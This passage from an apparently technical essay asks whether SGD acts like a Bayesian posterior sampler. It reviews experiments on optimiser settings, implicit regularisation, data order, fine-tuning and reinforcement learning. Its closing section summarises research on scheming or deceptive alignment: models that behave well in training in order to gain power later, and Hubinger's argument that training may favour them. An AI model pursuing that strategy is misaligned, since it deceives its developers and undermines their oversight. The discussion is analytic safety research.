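They count a network as part of the region if the predictions never change by more than a set amount, usually a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.01 nats, along the straight path to it from the trained network. To measure the region's size, they choose a random direction in weight space and search along it for the distance r at which the change in predictions reaches this limit. In n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of r^n over all directions. To get a probability, they weight each point by the Gaussian density used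 to initialise the network.

The average is hard to estimate because a few directions with unusually large r dominate it. Suppose an ellipsoid has a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. In high dimensions, almost every random direction gives r ≈ 1.4, whereas a sphere of the same volume has a radius of 10. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical estimate would be too small by a factor of about 10^850.

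Large overestimates are very unlikely, since an estimate that is right on average has at most a 1 in 10^m chance of exceeding the true value by a factor of 10^m. Scherlis and Belrose can therefore treat the result as a lower bound and prefer whichever method gives the largest value. They use the Adam optimiser's running averages of squared gradients to find flat directions, and get better estimates by sampling those directions more often.

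For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate the probability of drawing such a network at random as one in 10^360,000,000, or about 12 decimal digits for each weight. The estimated volume dropped rapidly at the start of training and then shrank smoothly. They interpret this as the model becoming more complex as it learns, because a smaller region takes more information to specify.

They also compared two image networks with 3.4 million weights each, trained on CIFAR-10. One had an extra term in its loss that rewarded it for doing badly on a separate set of images. This "poisoned" network still had a low training loss but generalised worse. Its region was larger than the normal network's for much of training, but smaller at the end. The order reversed after about 30,000 steps, around when the loss on ordinary validation images and the loss on the separate set diverged strongly. The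 difference in size was also visible on clean training images, where the two networks behaved indistinguishably.

Scherlis and Belrose describe their results as broadly consistent with the volume hypothesis. They think it likely false that training samples exactly from the posterior, and they prefer weaker versions. To state one of these, let A and B be two sets of networks with low training loss. Then

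log [P(A) / P(B)] = log [V(A) / V(B)] + log [D(A) / D(B)]

where P is the probability that training ends in the set, V is its volume under the starting distribution, and D is the average factor by which training makes its members more probable than they were at the start. If training sampled exactly from the posterior and the two sets had equal loss, the last term would be zero. The weaker hypothesis requires only that the volume term is larger than the last one.

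The weaker hypothesis allows enormous errors. If A had 10^1,000,000 times the volume of B, but training favoured individual members of B by a factor of 10^400,000, the hypothesis would still hold. Volume would correctly predict that training finds A more often than B, but it would underestimate the relative frequency of B by 400,000 orders of magnitude.

The experiments do not measure the last term. The poisoned network's smaller volume is consistent with the idea that random weights rarely produce functions that generalise badly, but Scherlis and Belrose obtained that network by changing the loss, so they did not observe how often ordinary training would produce it. The figure for Pythia is a prior probability, and we cannot calculate the model's posterior probability from it without the total prior probability of all other networks that fit the same text.

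The estimates also depend on the definition of the region. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the permitted change in predictions, the volume scaled roughly as it would in a quadratic bowl with n dimensions. Studies of the local learning coefficient, which measure volume by training loss, find much slower scaling. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that their result differs because they used changes in predictions, or because the Gaussian weighting limits how much flat directions can contribute.

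They propose testing this more directly by estimating the volume of starting weights from which training leads to a given behaviour. This volume is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces the behaviour, so comparing it with the volume around the trained network would show how far training departs from the prior.

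## How much do optimiser settings change the function learned?

Guess-and-check has no learning rate, batch size or stopping time. Once we fix the architecture, the prior over weights and the training set, each function has a single posterior probability. If two settings of an optimiser produce different distributions over functions, at most one of them can match the posterior. So we can detect departures from the posterior by comparing settings, without calculating the posterior. On small image problems, the settings change the average test error by a factor of two or three. In very simple models, they can determine which function gradient descent finds among those that fit the training set.

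### Error rates on MNIST

Mingard and colleagues varied the optimiser settings on their odd-or-even MNIST problem, using cross-entropy loss. The table shows the average test error after the first pass with no training errors and, where they continued training, after another 64 passes.

| Optimiser | Batch size | Error at first perfect fit | Error after 64 more passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 32 | 1.13% | – |
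| Adam | 128 | 2.20% | 1.73% |
| Adam | 512 | 2.67% | – |
| Adam, learning rate four times higher | 512 | 2.14% | – |
| Adagrad | 128 | 2.63% | 2.19% |
| Adadelta | 128 | 1.23% | 1.17% |
| RMSprop | 128 | 1.02% | 1.01% |

Stopping time had the smallest effect. Further training cut the error by about a fifth for Adam and Adagrad and hardly changed it for the other two optimisers. Batch size and the choice of optimiser each changed the error by a factor of more than two.

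Small batches may help partly because they allow more steps per pass through the data. One pass through 10,000 images takes 313 steps with batches of 32 but only 20 with batches of 512. The extra steps probably don't explain the whole benefit, since training for 64 more passes at a batch size of 128, or about 5,000 steps, closed less than half of the gap between batch sizes of 128 and 32.

The highest error at the first perfect fit is 2.6 times the lowest, so the posterior's average error must differ from at least one of them by a factor of 1.6 or more. This conclusion doesn't depend on a Gaussian process or on expectation propagation. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because the later Adagrad and RMSprop figures each come from more than 200,000 runs. But the highest and lowest errors differ by fewer than two test images per network, and Mingard and colleagues warn that their results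 don't show RMSprop to be better in general.

Larger batches don't consistently improve or worsen generalisation. With squared loss, Adam generalised better with batches of 128 than of 32 because it found the most probable functions more often.

Optimiser settings with the same average error also don't necessarily find the same functions equally often. With Adam, quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 brought the average error close to that at a batch size of 128, and made the probabilities of the most common functions more similar. But across the whole range of functions, the two batch sizes agreed more closely when they had the same learning rate, even though their errors differed.

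At a batch size of 128, Adam and Adagrad produced similar distributions over functions, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably from each other. Adam with a batch size of 32 closely resembled RMSprop with a batch size of 128, so the differences depend on the combination of optimiser and batch size.

Mingard and colleagues argue that the prior explains why large networks generalise at all, and that optimiser settings matter for the separate question of how tuning makes them generalise better. The sizes of the effects support this. A function chosen uniformly at random from those that fit the training data would label all 100 test images correctly about once in 10^30 tries. If errors were spread thinly over many images, networks averaging 1.02 errors would make none about 36 percent of the time, and networks averaging 2.67 would make none about 7 percent of the time.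 The settings would then change the probability of the correct function by a factor of about five, which is tiny compared with 10^30 but large enough to matter when estimating how often training produces a particular function.

### Large steps act like a penalty

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, while the loss keeps changing along each step. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated the effect of this mismatch. If the weights moved continuously downhill for a time h, they would end at

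θ − h∇L + (h²/2)A∇L

ignoring smaller terms, where A is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss L. A single step of gradient descent with learning rate h leaves out the last term. To make a continuous path end where the step does, we have to replace the loss with

L̃ = L + (h/4)‖∇L‖²

The extra term penalises large gradients and grows with the learning rate. It is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so every perfect fit remains a minimum. But it changes the route training takes, and therefore which perfect fit training reaches.

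Barrett and Dherin illustrate this with f(x) = uwx, the model that Ziyin and colleagues also studied. Larger steps lead to perfect fits where u² + w² is smaller, but all perfect fits compute the same function. To let the step size change the function as well, we can add a second input:

f(x₁, x₂) = u(wx₁ + x₂)

Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 0) with a target of 1. The model fits whenever uw = 1, but it predicts u for the new input (0, 1). The table shows where gradient descent ends if it starts at u = 1 and w = 0.

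| Learning rate | Final w | Prediction for (0, 1) | u² + w² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 0.79 | 1.27 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 0.79 | 1.26 | 2.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

As in Ziyin and colleagues' analysis, each step multiplies the imbalance u² − w² by 1 − h²g², where h is the learning rate and g = uw − 1 is the current error. When h is small, training takes about 1/h steps and each changes the imbalance by order h², so the total change goes to zero as h shrinks. In this model, learning rates up to 0.1 have almost no effect on the function, but a learning rate of 1 lowers the prediction by about a fifth. Guess-and-check would give the same distribution of predictions in every row.

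In networks trained on MNIST, Barrett and Dherin found that higher learning rates led to smaller gradients, a flatter loss surface around the learned weights and better test accuracy. They compared the networks at their best test accuracy, which is not when an ordinary training run would stop. When they added the penalty explicitly to the loss of an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, its test accuracy rose by more than 12 percent.

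### Why batch size enters the penalty

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. They averaged over every order in which SGD could use the batches in one pass. The average path then follows the loss

L̃ = L + (h/4) × average of ‖∇L_k‖² over the batches

where L_k is the loss on batch k. If the batch size B is much smaller than the dataset, this is approximately

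L̃ ≈ L + (h/4)‖∇L‖² + (h/4B)V

where V is the variance of the single-example gradients, summed over all the weights. When batches are small, the last term dominates, so multiplying the learning rate and batch size by the same number leaves the penalty almost unchanged.

Similarly, a higher learning rate compensated for larger batches in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, but those experiments used Adam. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) shows that the corresponding term for Adam involves the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Depending on the settings and the stage of training, the term either penalises this sum or, more typically, makes it harder to reduce. The theory of plain SGD may therefore predict an effect in the wrong direction for Adam.

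Smith and colleagues tested the penalty on a residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 passes with batches of 32. Test accuracy was highest at a learning rate of 1/64, 16 times the rate that gave the best training accuracy. They then trained at a learning rate of 1/512 and added the penalty explicitly, with a coefficient λ in place of h. This improved test accuracy, and the best λ was also 1/64. With the penalty in the loss, the same learning rate gave the best training and test accuracy, so most of the benefit of large steps seems to have come from the penalty.

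Another of their experiments separates the effect of large steps from that of random noise by taking n small steps on each batch before moving to the next. To leading order, this has the same noise as one step n times as large, but the penalty is n times weaker. The best test accuracy was 93.5 percent with one step per batch and 88.8 percent with 16, so the error rose by about 70 percent. This is evidence against Smith and Le's proposal that SGD's effective temperature controls how well it generalises.

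The formula is less reliable than this success suggests. Smith and colleagues derive it by assuming that the learning rate times the number of batches per pass through the data is small, but with 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, that product is about 24. They call the assumption "an extreme approximation" and warn that the neglected terms may matter at practical learning rates.

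### Some solutions are too sharp to reach

A large learning rate can also rule out some solutions. Near a minimum with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with learning rate h multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ha. If a is greater than 2/h, the weights overshoot by more each time. Full-batch gradient descent therefore can't settle at a minimum whose largest curvature exceeds 2/h, which is 20 for a learning rate of 0.1 and 200 for 0.01.

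Training often reaches this limit. Huang and Deng describe how the steepest curvature rises during full-batch training until it is about 2/h and then stays there, a regime called the edge of stability. Higher-order terms in the loss keep the weights from diverging by pushing them back towards flatter regions. With small batches, the noise usually keeps the curvature below the limit, so SGD tends to find flatter solutions than full-batch training at the same learning rate.

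In the two-weight model, the steepest curvature at a perfect fit is u² + w², so the limit on curvature restricts the function. At a learning rate of 0.5, the curvature cannot exceed 4, so the size of the prediction for (0, 1) must be between 0.52 and 1.93. A posterior with standard Gaussian priors on both weights puts about 13 percent of its probability outside the permitted range. At a learning rate of 0.1, that share falls to about 1 in 100,000. At a learning rate of 1, the only permitted predictions are 1 and −1.

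The limit does not necessarily rule out 13 percent of the functions a real network might learn, because rescaling the weights of a ReLU network changes the curvature without changing the function. The limit excludes a function only if every weight setting that computes it is too sharp, and SGD might rarely have found such a function even without the limit. But the limit depends on the learning rate and the posterior does not, so a posterior calculation cannot account for the limit.

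### Noisy labels keep the weights moving

Under squared loss, training normally stops at a perfect fit. If we add fresh random noise to the labels at every step, the gradients never vanish, so the weights drift along the set of perfect fits.

Suppose the noise in each label has variance σ². At a perfect fit to the clean labels, the average squared gradient of a batch is σ²/B times the trace of A, which is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. Substituting this into Smith and colleagues' formula gives a penalty of

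(hσ²/4B) × trace of A

The penalty pushes the weights towards flatter perfect fits. In the two-weight model, g now keeps fluctuating, so the imbalance between the weights keeps shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.1 and σ = 0.5, label noise alone halves the imbalance about every 280 steps. A run that starts at u = 1 and w = 0 therefore ends close to u = w = 1, even with a learning rate that barely affected the prediction when the labels were clean.

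Allowing for label noise in the likelihood spreads the posterior over more weight settings and does not concentrate it on the flattest ones. Given enough time, the drift could therefore move training far from the posterior, even with small steps.

This mechanism needs fresh label noise, but incorrect labels in a dataset usually stay the same from one pass to the next. A large network can fit these fixed errors, and under squared loss the drift then stops. The mechanism therefore doesn't readily explain why SGD made so many more errors than the NNGP in Mingard and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels. Huang and Deng also note that the preference for flatter solutions can reverse when some examples have noisier labels than others. The penalty then gives the gradients of those examples more weight, so the point with the lowest penalty may not be the flattest one.

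### Does the randomness of the batches matter?

If SGD's advantage comes from a penalty on gradients, full-batch training should do as well once we add that penalty to the loss. Geiping and colleagues found that full-batch gradient descent with an explicit penalty on large batch gradients performs as well as SGD, as summarised in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026).

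This is evidence that networks can generalise well without random batches, as we would expect if the sampling claim were true. But it doesn't show that optimiser settings are unimportant, because full-batch training needed the added penalty to match SGD. The two methods could also reach the same accuracy by finding different functions.

Corlouer and colleagues studied the effect of batch noise in deep linear networks. The network has to learn a target matrix, whose strongest patterns have the largest singular values. With two layers, small starting weights and no noise, the strength z of a pattern with singular value s grows according to

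dz/dt = 2z(s − z)

If two patterns both start with a strength of 0.01, the one with s = 4 reaches half its final strength at t = 0.75 and the one with s = 1 at t = 2.3, so the network learns them one after another.

Corlouer and colleagues find that batch noise makes each pattern take longer to learn but does not change the order in which the patterns are learned. Without label noise, SGD learns each pattern to the same final strength as gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, but label noise makes the strengths fluctuate around those values. The derivation assumes that the layers stay balanced and aligned with the target, but their experiments gave qualitatively similar results without these assumptions.

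Stopping time could matter much more than batch noise in such a network. At t = 1.5, the stronger pattern in the example is almost fully learned, while the weaker one has reached only 17 percent of its final strength. Stopping there would give a function close to a rank-one matrix, although the target has rank two. Mingard and colleagues' networks had already fitted every training label when training stopped, which may be why further training changed their functions so little.

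The agreement on the final strengths is weak evidence about which function SGD tends to find when many fit the data. Corlouer and colleagues draw fresh examples at every step, and in that setting only the target matrix minimises the loss. Earlier results they cite suggest that noise can matter when several functions fit. Pesme and colleagues showed that it leads to sparser solutions in diagonal linear networks, a simpler model in which each weight acts on one input. Wang and Jacot showed that, in deep linear networks, SGD's noise cannot move the weights from a low-rank matrix back to a higher-rank one, whereas Langevin noise can. Since the rank of the matrix is a property of the function, SGD could stay at a simpler function that a Langevin sampler would eventually leave.

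## Does the posterior picture fit language models trained in one pass?

Most experiments on the sampling claim use small classifiers trained until they fit every label. A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large amount of text, and it never fits that text perfectly. We can still define a posterior for it, but with so much text the prior matters mainly among functions with almost equal training losses. Batch noise seems to matter less when every batch contains new data. But trained models retain faint traces of the order in which they saw their data, and exact posterior samples would not.

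### Rewriting the posterior for log loss

One-pass training differs from the earlier experiments in several ways:

- Training uses each token about once, though some models make a second, partial pass.
- The loss never reaches zero, because many different tokens can follow the same context.
- Training stops when the compute budget runs out. As Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, explain, developers stop far short of convergence because a larger model trained on fewer tokens would make better use of the same compute.

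The all-or-nothing likelihood is useless here, since no function predicts every token with certainty. A function f now gives a probability to each possible next token in each context, and the probability it gives to the whole training text is the product of these. If L(f) is the average of −ln(probability) over n tokens, the product is exp(−nL(f)), so

P_B(f|S) ∝ P(f) exp(−nL(f))

L is measured in nats. Suppose n is a trillion and f has a prior probability e^1000 times smaller than g's, but a slightly lower loss. The table shows how much lower f's loss has to be.

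| Loss advantage of f, nats per token | Likelihood ratio, f to g | Posterior odds, f to g |
|---|---|---|
| 10^-10 | e^100 | e^-900 |
| 10^-9 | e^1000 | 1 |
| 1.1 × 10^-9 | e^1100 | e^100 |
| 10^-8 | e^10,000 | e^9000 |

A difference of 10^-9 nats per token exactly cancels the prior factor, but is too small for any ordinary evaluation to detect. If the gap between two models' losses varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, measuring its average to within 10^-9 nats would take about 10^14 tokens.

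The prior can still determine how a model behaves in rare situations. Suppose f and g make the same predictions except in contexts that account for one token in a billion, where f does better by one nat per token. The training text contains about 1,000 such tokens, so they provide about 1,000 nats of evidence for f, roughly enough to cancel the prior factor of e^1000 in favor of g. If the contexts never occur in the text, g stays e^1000 times as probable as f.

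Prior ratios between real networks could be much larger than e^1000. Scherlis and Belrose estimate the prior probability of Pythia 31M at one in 10^360,000,000, or about e^-830,000,000. Spread over 300 billion training tokens, those 830 million nats come to a little under 0.003 nats per token. Even a network with a prior probability close to 1 would have a lower posterior probability than Pythia 31M if its loss were 0.01 nats per token higher.

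Stopping early causes a further mismatch. If another network's loss is 0.01 nats per token lower than the trained network's, its likelihood on a trillion tokens is e^(10^10) times higher. Unless the trained network's prior probability is higher by a similar factor, a typical posterior sample would fit the text better than the trained network. At best, training that stops this early samples a tempered posterior, in which the data count for less, so anyone claiming that SGD samples from the log-loss posterior has to specify a temperature.

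### Batch noise when the data are always fresh

When data is repeated, batch noise can affect which of many good fits SGD reaches. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) tested whether batch noise also has this effect in a single pass. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-5m, a synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million images, and GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, on C4, a collection of web text. They also trained a convolutional network on ImageNet, using ten passes over randomly altered images to imitate fresh data. For comparison, they trained each network with repeated passes over a small subset of its data, such as 50,000 of the CIFAR-5m images or about 100 million tokens of C4.

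With repeated data, large batches lowered the test loss faster at first, but small batches generally overtook them. With fresh data, large batches gave a lower test loss after any given number of steps in all three systems.

Vyas and colleagues tested whether the large-batch runs had found a different kind of function or had followed the same path with less noise. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences and switched to 512 after 2,880 steps, 60 percent of the way through. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a model trained with large batches throughout, shifted in time. In a similar experiment, soon after the switch, the model's predicted probabilities differed from those of a large-batch model with equal loss about as much as those of two large-batch models with different random starts differed from each other.

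Their "golden path" hypothesis is that, in one-pass training, SGD takes noisy steps along roughly the path of noiseless gradient descent. If they are right, batch size should contribute little to any difference between P_SGD and P_B. But noiseless gradient descent may also differ from the posterior. The comparison also averages over ordinary test data, so it would miss differences in rare contexts. Other training choices still matter, since weight decay improved some of the one-pass runs.

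The result conflicts with the theory of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, who derived their penalty on batch gradients for a single pass through the data. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and report seeing no effect of such a bias on the function learned. The penalty may exist but be too weak to matter while the loss is still falling quickly.

Comparing runs after the same number of steps favours large batches, because a step with 512 sequences uses eight times as much data as one with 64. Marek and colleagues instead compared runs after the same number of tokens, with batch sizes from 1 to 4,096. In a model with 30 million weights, they tuned each optimiser separately at each batch size. Every optimiser did best with the smallest batches, where the differences between optimisers were also smallest. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, plain SGD with one sequence per batch matched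 a standard AdamW recipe with 512.

Marek and colleagues blame poor tuning for earlier reports, including Vyas and colleagues', that small batches work badly. They attribute the success of small batches to the larger number of steps, which is an advantage in efficiency, not evidence of a useful bias. But both groups mostly compared losses, and models with the same loss can still differ.

### Equal loss, different models

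In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences using artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They generated some of it from random grammars and some from an existing language model restricted to 2,000 tokens. They then trained masked language models, which fill in hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, until the loss almost reached its minimum.

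Language models with the same pretraining loss still differed in accuracy when researchers adapted them to new tasks. Accuracy kept rising after the pretraining loss had levelled off, and larger models did better than smaller ones with the same loss. Ordinary training also did better than training with an added objective designed to harm later performance. Among models with equal loss, those in flatter regions of the loss landscape adapted better.

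Liu and colleagues prove that SGD drifts towards flatter solutions once the loss is close to its minimum. Fresh label noise drives this drift, and text naturally contains such noise because the token that fills a given gap varies from one occurrence to the next.

This is compatible with the result of Vyas and colleagues, who compared the outputs of models that were still far from the minimum loss. Liu and colleagues' models had nearly reached the minimum, where all models must give almost the same probabilities on ordinary text. Under the definition of a function used in most sampling experiments, these models compute nearly the same function, so their differences are not direct evidence against P_SGD ≈ P_B. But a posterior over functions on ordinary text could not predict which of these models would adapt best.

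Differences of this kind also appear in larger models trained on real text. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes training a model with a billion weights and including a short phase that penalises sharp solutions. With this phase, the model forgot less when the researchers trained it further on three of four new datasets. Changes that reduced forgetting did not always improve the loss before this further training.

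### Does the order of the data leave traces?

If the training documents are assumed to be independent, the likelihood is a product with one factor per document. Reordering the factors doesn't change the product, so the posterior is the same whatever order the documents come in.

The order of the training examples affects the result of SGD in some cases and not in others. Suppose a model has a single weight w, and each example is a number x that moves w by h(x − w), where h is the learning rate. If h is constant at 0.01, the last example has about 150 times as much influence on w as one 500 steps earlier. If h is instead 1/t at step t, w is the exact average of the examples so far, so their order makes no difference. Practitioners lower the learning rate during training, but nothing guarantees that this cancels the effect of order in a neural network.

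Two models trained on different shufflings of the data will usually differ, but so do two samples from one posterior, so this alone isn't evidence against the sampling claim. The claim fails if a model's behaviour correlates with the order of its training data.

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that language models gave slightly higher probabilities to passages that came later in their training. They tested two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose developers had shuffled the data at random. For up to a million short passages from each model's training data, they compared the probability the model gave to the passage with the passage's position in training. A Pythia model trained on similar data in an independent order showed almost no correlation between the two. The test was sensitive enough to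 suggest that the documentation of one Pythia model lists the wrong dataset.

The correlations were between 0.001 and 0.1, so order explains at most about 1 percent of the variation in the passages' ranks. This rules out exact posterior sampling but is compatible with a close approximation.

Training on the data again does not remove the traces. The order of the first pass was still detectable in one OLMo model after 544 billion more tokens of training, and in a second model after 2.3 trillion more. Kuditipudi and colleagues also trained small models on children's stories for up to ten passes, reshuffling each time, and could still detect the order of many of the earlier passes.

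Training order also affects a model's internal activations. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, trained a language model with a billion weights on six sets of facts, one after another, using invented names so that it could not rely on earlier knowledge. A linear classifier given only the model's activations distinguished names in the first set from names in the last with about 90 percent accuracy. After 30 more passes over all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The effect also appeared when each stage used its examples only once. When the researchers mixed the sets from the start, accuracy fell to 50 percent.

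Deliberate ordering can have larger effects. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that models trained on data sorted by difficulty did better than models trained on the same data shuffled. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, report that models with 100 million to a billion weights ended with a higher loss on English if they spent the first half of training on code, mathematics or another language. This is weaker evidence about order, because the models that started with English also saw more English in total, which would lower the loss of a posterior sample too.

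With ordinary shuffling, the broad results of training vary little. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 new models with up to 410 million weights, varying both the starting weights and the data order. They found highly consistent training dynamics, apart from a few outliers.

Smaller differences between such models can still matter. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for an animal and trained a "student" on number sequences the teacher generated. Among runs where the student's preference exceeded that of every control, the median increase was 35 percentage points when the student and teacher came from the same pretrained model. It was 6 points when they came from two pretrained models that shared starting weights but not data order.

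### Pretraining as Bayesian updating

It is infeasible to compute a posterior over every function a language model could compute, but in a simple enough task a few candidate functions may account for nearly all of a network's behaviour. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied such tasks in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025). In one, each training sequence lists coloured balls drawn from one of D urns, and a transformer must predict the next ball.

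They compared the network with two ideal predictors. The memorising predictor, M, is given the D training urns and computes the probability that the balls came from each one. The generalising predictor, G, has a prior that allows any mixture of colours. Suppose there are two training urns, one 90 percent red and the other 10 percent red, and the first ball is red. M gives the 90 percent urn a probability of 0.9 and predicts another red ball with probability 0.82, while G predicts one with probability 2/3.

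Networks trained on many urns behaved like G, and those trained on few behaved like M. With intermediate numbers, they first resembled G and later switched to M. Wurgaft and colleagues model the switch with the log-odds of M against G after N training steps:

η = γN^(1−α) ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

ΔL is G's average loss on the training tasks minus M's. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data needed to run them. The predicted output is a weighted average of M and G, with weight 1/(1 + e^−η) on M. G has the advantage early in training because it is simpler, but M fits the training tasks better, and the advantage from this better fit grows with N.

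The researchers fitted α, β and γ to the outputs of networks at some combinations of N and D, and the formula also predicted the outputs at other combinations. On average, it explained 97 percent of the variance in a linear regression task, and its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the networks' predictions in the urn task. The predicted weight on M had a correlation of at least 0.98 in all three tasks with how much nearer the network was to M than to G.

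This success depends on two departures from Bayes' rule as it applies to P_B. First, the evidence for M grows like N^(1−α) rather than in proportion to N, which is equivalent to a tempered posterior whose temperature rises as N^α. If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity term would quadruple the time until the switch. Second, the complexity penalty is partly fitted to the results, since β falls as the networks get wider. Wurgaft and colleagues do not check the penalty against the probability that a network with random weights computes M or G.

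If evidence accumulated more slowly, the prior would have much more influence. If the same rule held for a language model with α = 0.5 and γ = 1, a trillion tokens would count as only a million. Offsetting a prior factor of e^1000 would then take a loss advantage of 10^-3 nats per token instead of 10^-9. This is only an illustration, because the exponent comes from small networks on artificial tasks and may be quite different for language models.

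The formula also describes one network that blends two predictors, whereas P_B describes how often separate training runs produce each function. An even blend of M and G in one run therefore doesn't mean that the run had a 50 percent chance of producing M.

M and G both do Bayesian updating within the context window, while the network's weights stay fixed. This updating gives the lowest loss on the tasks, so any optimiser that finds a low-loss solution should produce it. Evidence that a language model does Bayesian updating on its prompt therefore doesn't show that SGD sampled the model from a posterior.

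### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model further on a smaller dataset, which is called fine-tuning. Random weights no longer provide a sensible prior, because training starts from a network that has already learned a great deal. The natural replacement is a prior P₀ centred on the pretrained network:

P(f|S′) ∝ P₀(f) exp(−n′L′(f))

where S′ is the new dataset, n′ is its number of tokens and L′ is the average loss on it. With a million tokens, f needs a loss advantage of 10^-3 nats per token to offset a prior factor of e^1000, a million times as much as with a trillion. The prior therefore has much more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

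The right width for P₀ is unclear. Fine-tuning starts from one particular network, so a prior equal to the distribution of starting weights would give that network a probability of 1, and no amount of data could change that probability. Strict Bayesian updating would use the whole pretraining posterior as the new prior, but nobody can compute that posterior, and samplers that start from a trained network explore only the region around it.

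*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model with different optimisers and measured forgetting, the rise in loss on the original kind of text. At equal loss on the new data, forgetting depended strongly on the optimiser. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models forget less if fine-tuning uses the same optimiser as pretraining. One posterior cannot match several optimisers that forget by different amounts, whatever width we choose for P₀.

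In reinforcement learning, a model generates responses and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely. The likelihood above assumes a fixed dataset, but here the data depend on the model's own behaviour. A formula like Bayes' rule does apply to one common objective, which is the average reward minus b times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the pretrained model. The model that maximises it gives response y to prompt x with probability

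π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/b)

where π₀ is the pretrained model and r is the reward. This is a distribution over the responses of one ideal model. It is not a distribution over the functions that training might produce.

Training may also never reach this ideal, because it can only reward responses that the model gives. Suppose the pretrained model uses a certain strategy once in a billion responses, the strategy earns 3 more units of reward than any other, and b is 0.1. The ideal model would use it more than 99.9 percent of the time, because e^30 is about 10^13. But if training generates a million responses and nothing makes the strategy more common along the way, the strategy has only a 0.1 percent chance of appearing even once.

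No published experiment appears to have compared the functions that language models learn with samples from the corresponding posterior, whether for pretraining, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

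## Where do arguments about scheming assume a Bayesian sampler?

If SGD samples from the posterior, then among functions that fit the training data equally well, training produces each with probability proportional to its prior. Some AI safety researchers use this idea to predict which goals an AI system will learn, and in particular whether it will behave well in training only to gain power later. Some of their arguments depend on SGD acting like a posterior sampler, but others would hold even if it didn't, and a few would be wrong if it did.

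### Different goals, same training behaviour

Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, uses an example to show why fitting the data doesn't determine what a network has learned. Suppose all the blue shapes in the training images are of one kind and all the red shapes are of another. Sorting by colour and sorting by shape would give the same results until someone swapped the colours. Hubinger says that networks consistently learn to sort by colour, so inductive bias must determine which rule they learn.

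Goals can be ambiguous in the same way. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the screen, and the agent learned to go right instead of looking for the coin. Moving the coin around during training solves that problem. But more varied training doesn't help if two goals lead to the same behaviour in every situation the developers can create.

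*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) defines a schemer as a model that understands its training process and tries to score well so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Hubinger calls this deceptive alignment. For example, a model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time might do exactly what its developers reward, if it expects this to stop them from changing its goal before it can act freely. The same is true of a model that wants stamps.

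Carlsmith compares schemers with models that want what the developers specified, models that want reward for its own sake, and models with some other goal that happens to earn full reward. If all of them fit the training set S equally well, an exact posterior sampler with the all-or-nothing likelihood would choose between them by volume:

P_B(schemer|S) / P_B(non-schemer|S) = P(schemer that fits S) / P(non-schemer that fits S)

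Nobody has measured the probabilities on the right, which are the chances that random weights produce each kind of model. Most sampling experiments also compare outputs only on ordinary inputs, where a schemer and a well-behaved model could count as the same function. The formula only makes sense for functions defined over a much wider range of inputs, including those where a schemer would act against its developers.

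### Hubinger's argument from simplicity

Hubinger considers whether training has high or low path dependence. If it is high, similar training runs can end in very different models, depending on what each model learned early on. If it is low, they all converge on essentially the same simple solution. He leans slightly towards low path dependence, partly because he takes Mingard and colleagues' results to show that a Gaussian prior over weights explains most of deep learning's inductive bias. He also cites "grokking", in which a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm.

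His argument for low path dependence has roughly these steps:

1. Training is so varied that any model that does well must fully understand what the developers want and do it.
2. All such models have essentially the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ mainly in their goals.
3. If the developers want something complicated, it takes more information to specify that goal, or a pointer to it, than to specify the simplest long-term goal.
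4. SGD is more likely to find a simpler model than a more complex one that performs equally well.
5. SGD's preference for models that need little computation is too weak to reverse this.
6. SGD will therefore probably produce a schemer.

The sampling claim supports step 4, that SGD favours simpler models. If P_SGD ≈ P_B and random weights favour simple functions, step 4 follows for individual functions. But step 4 could also be true for another reason, such as an additional bias towards simplicity from SGD itself, so evidence against the sampling claim would weaken Hubinger's argument without refuting it.

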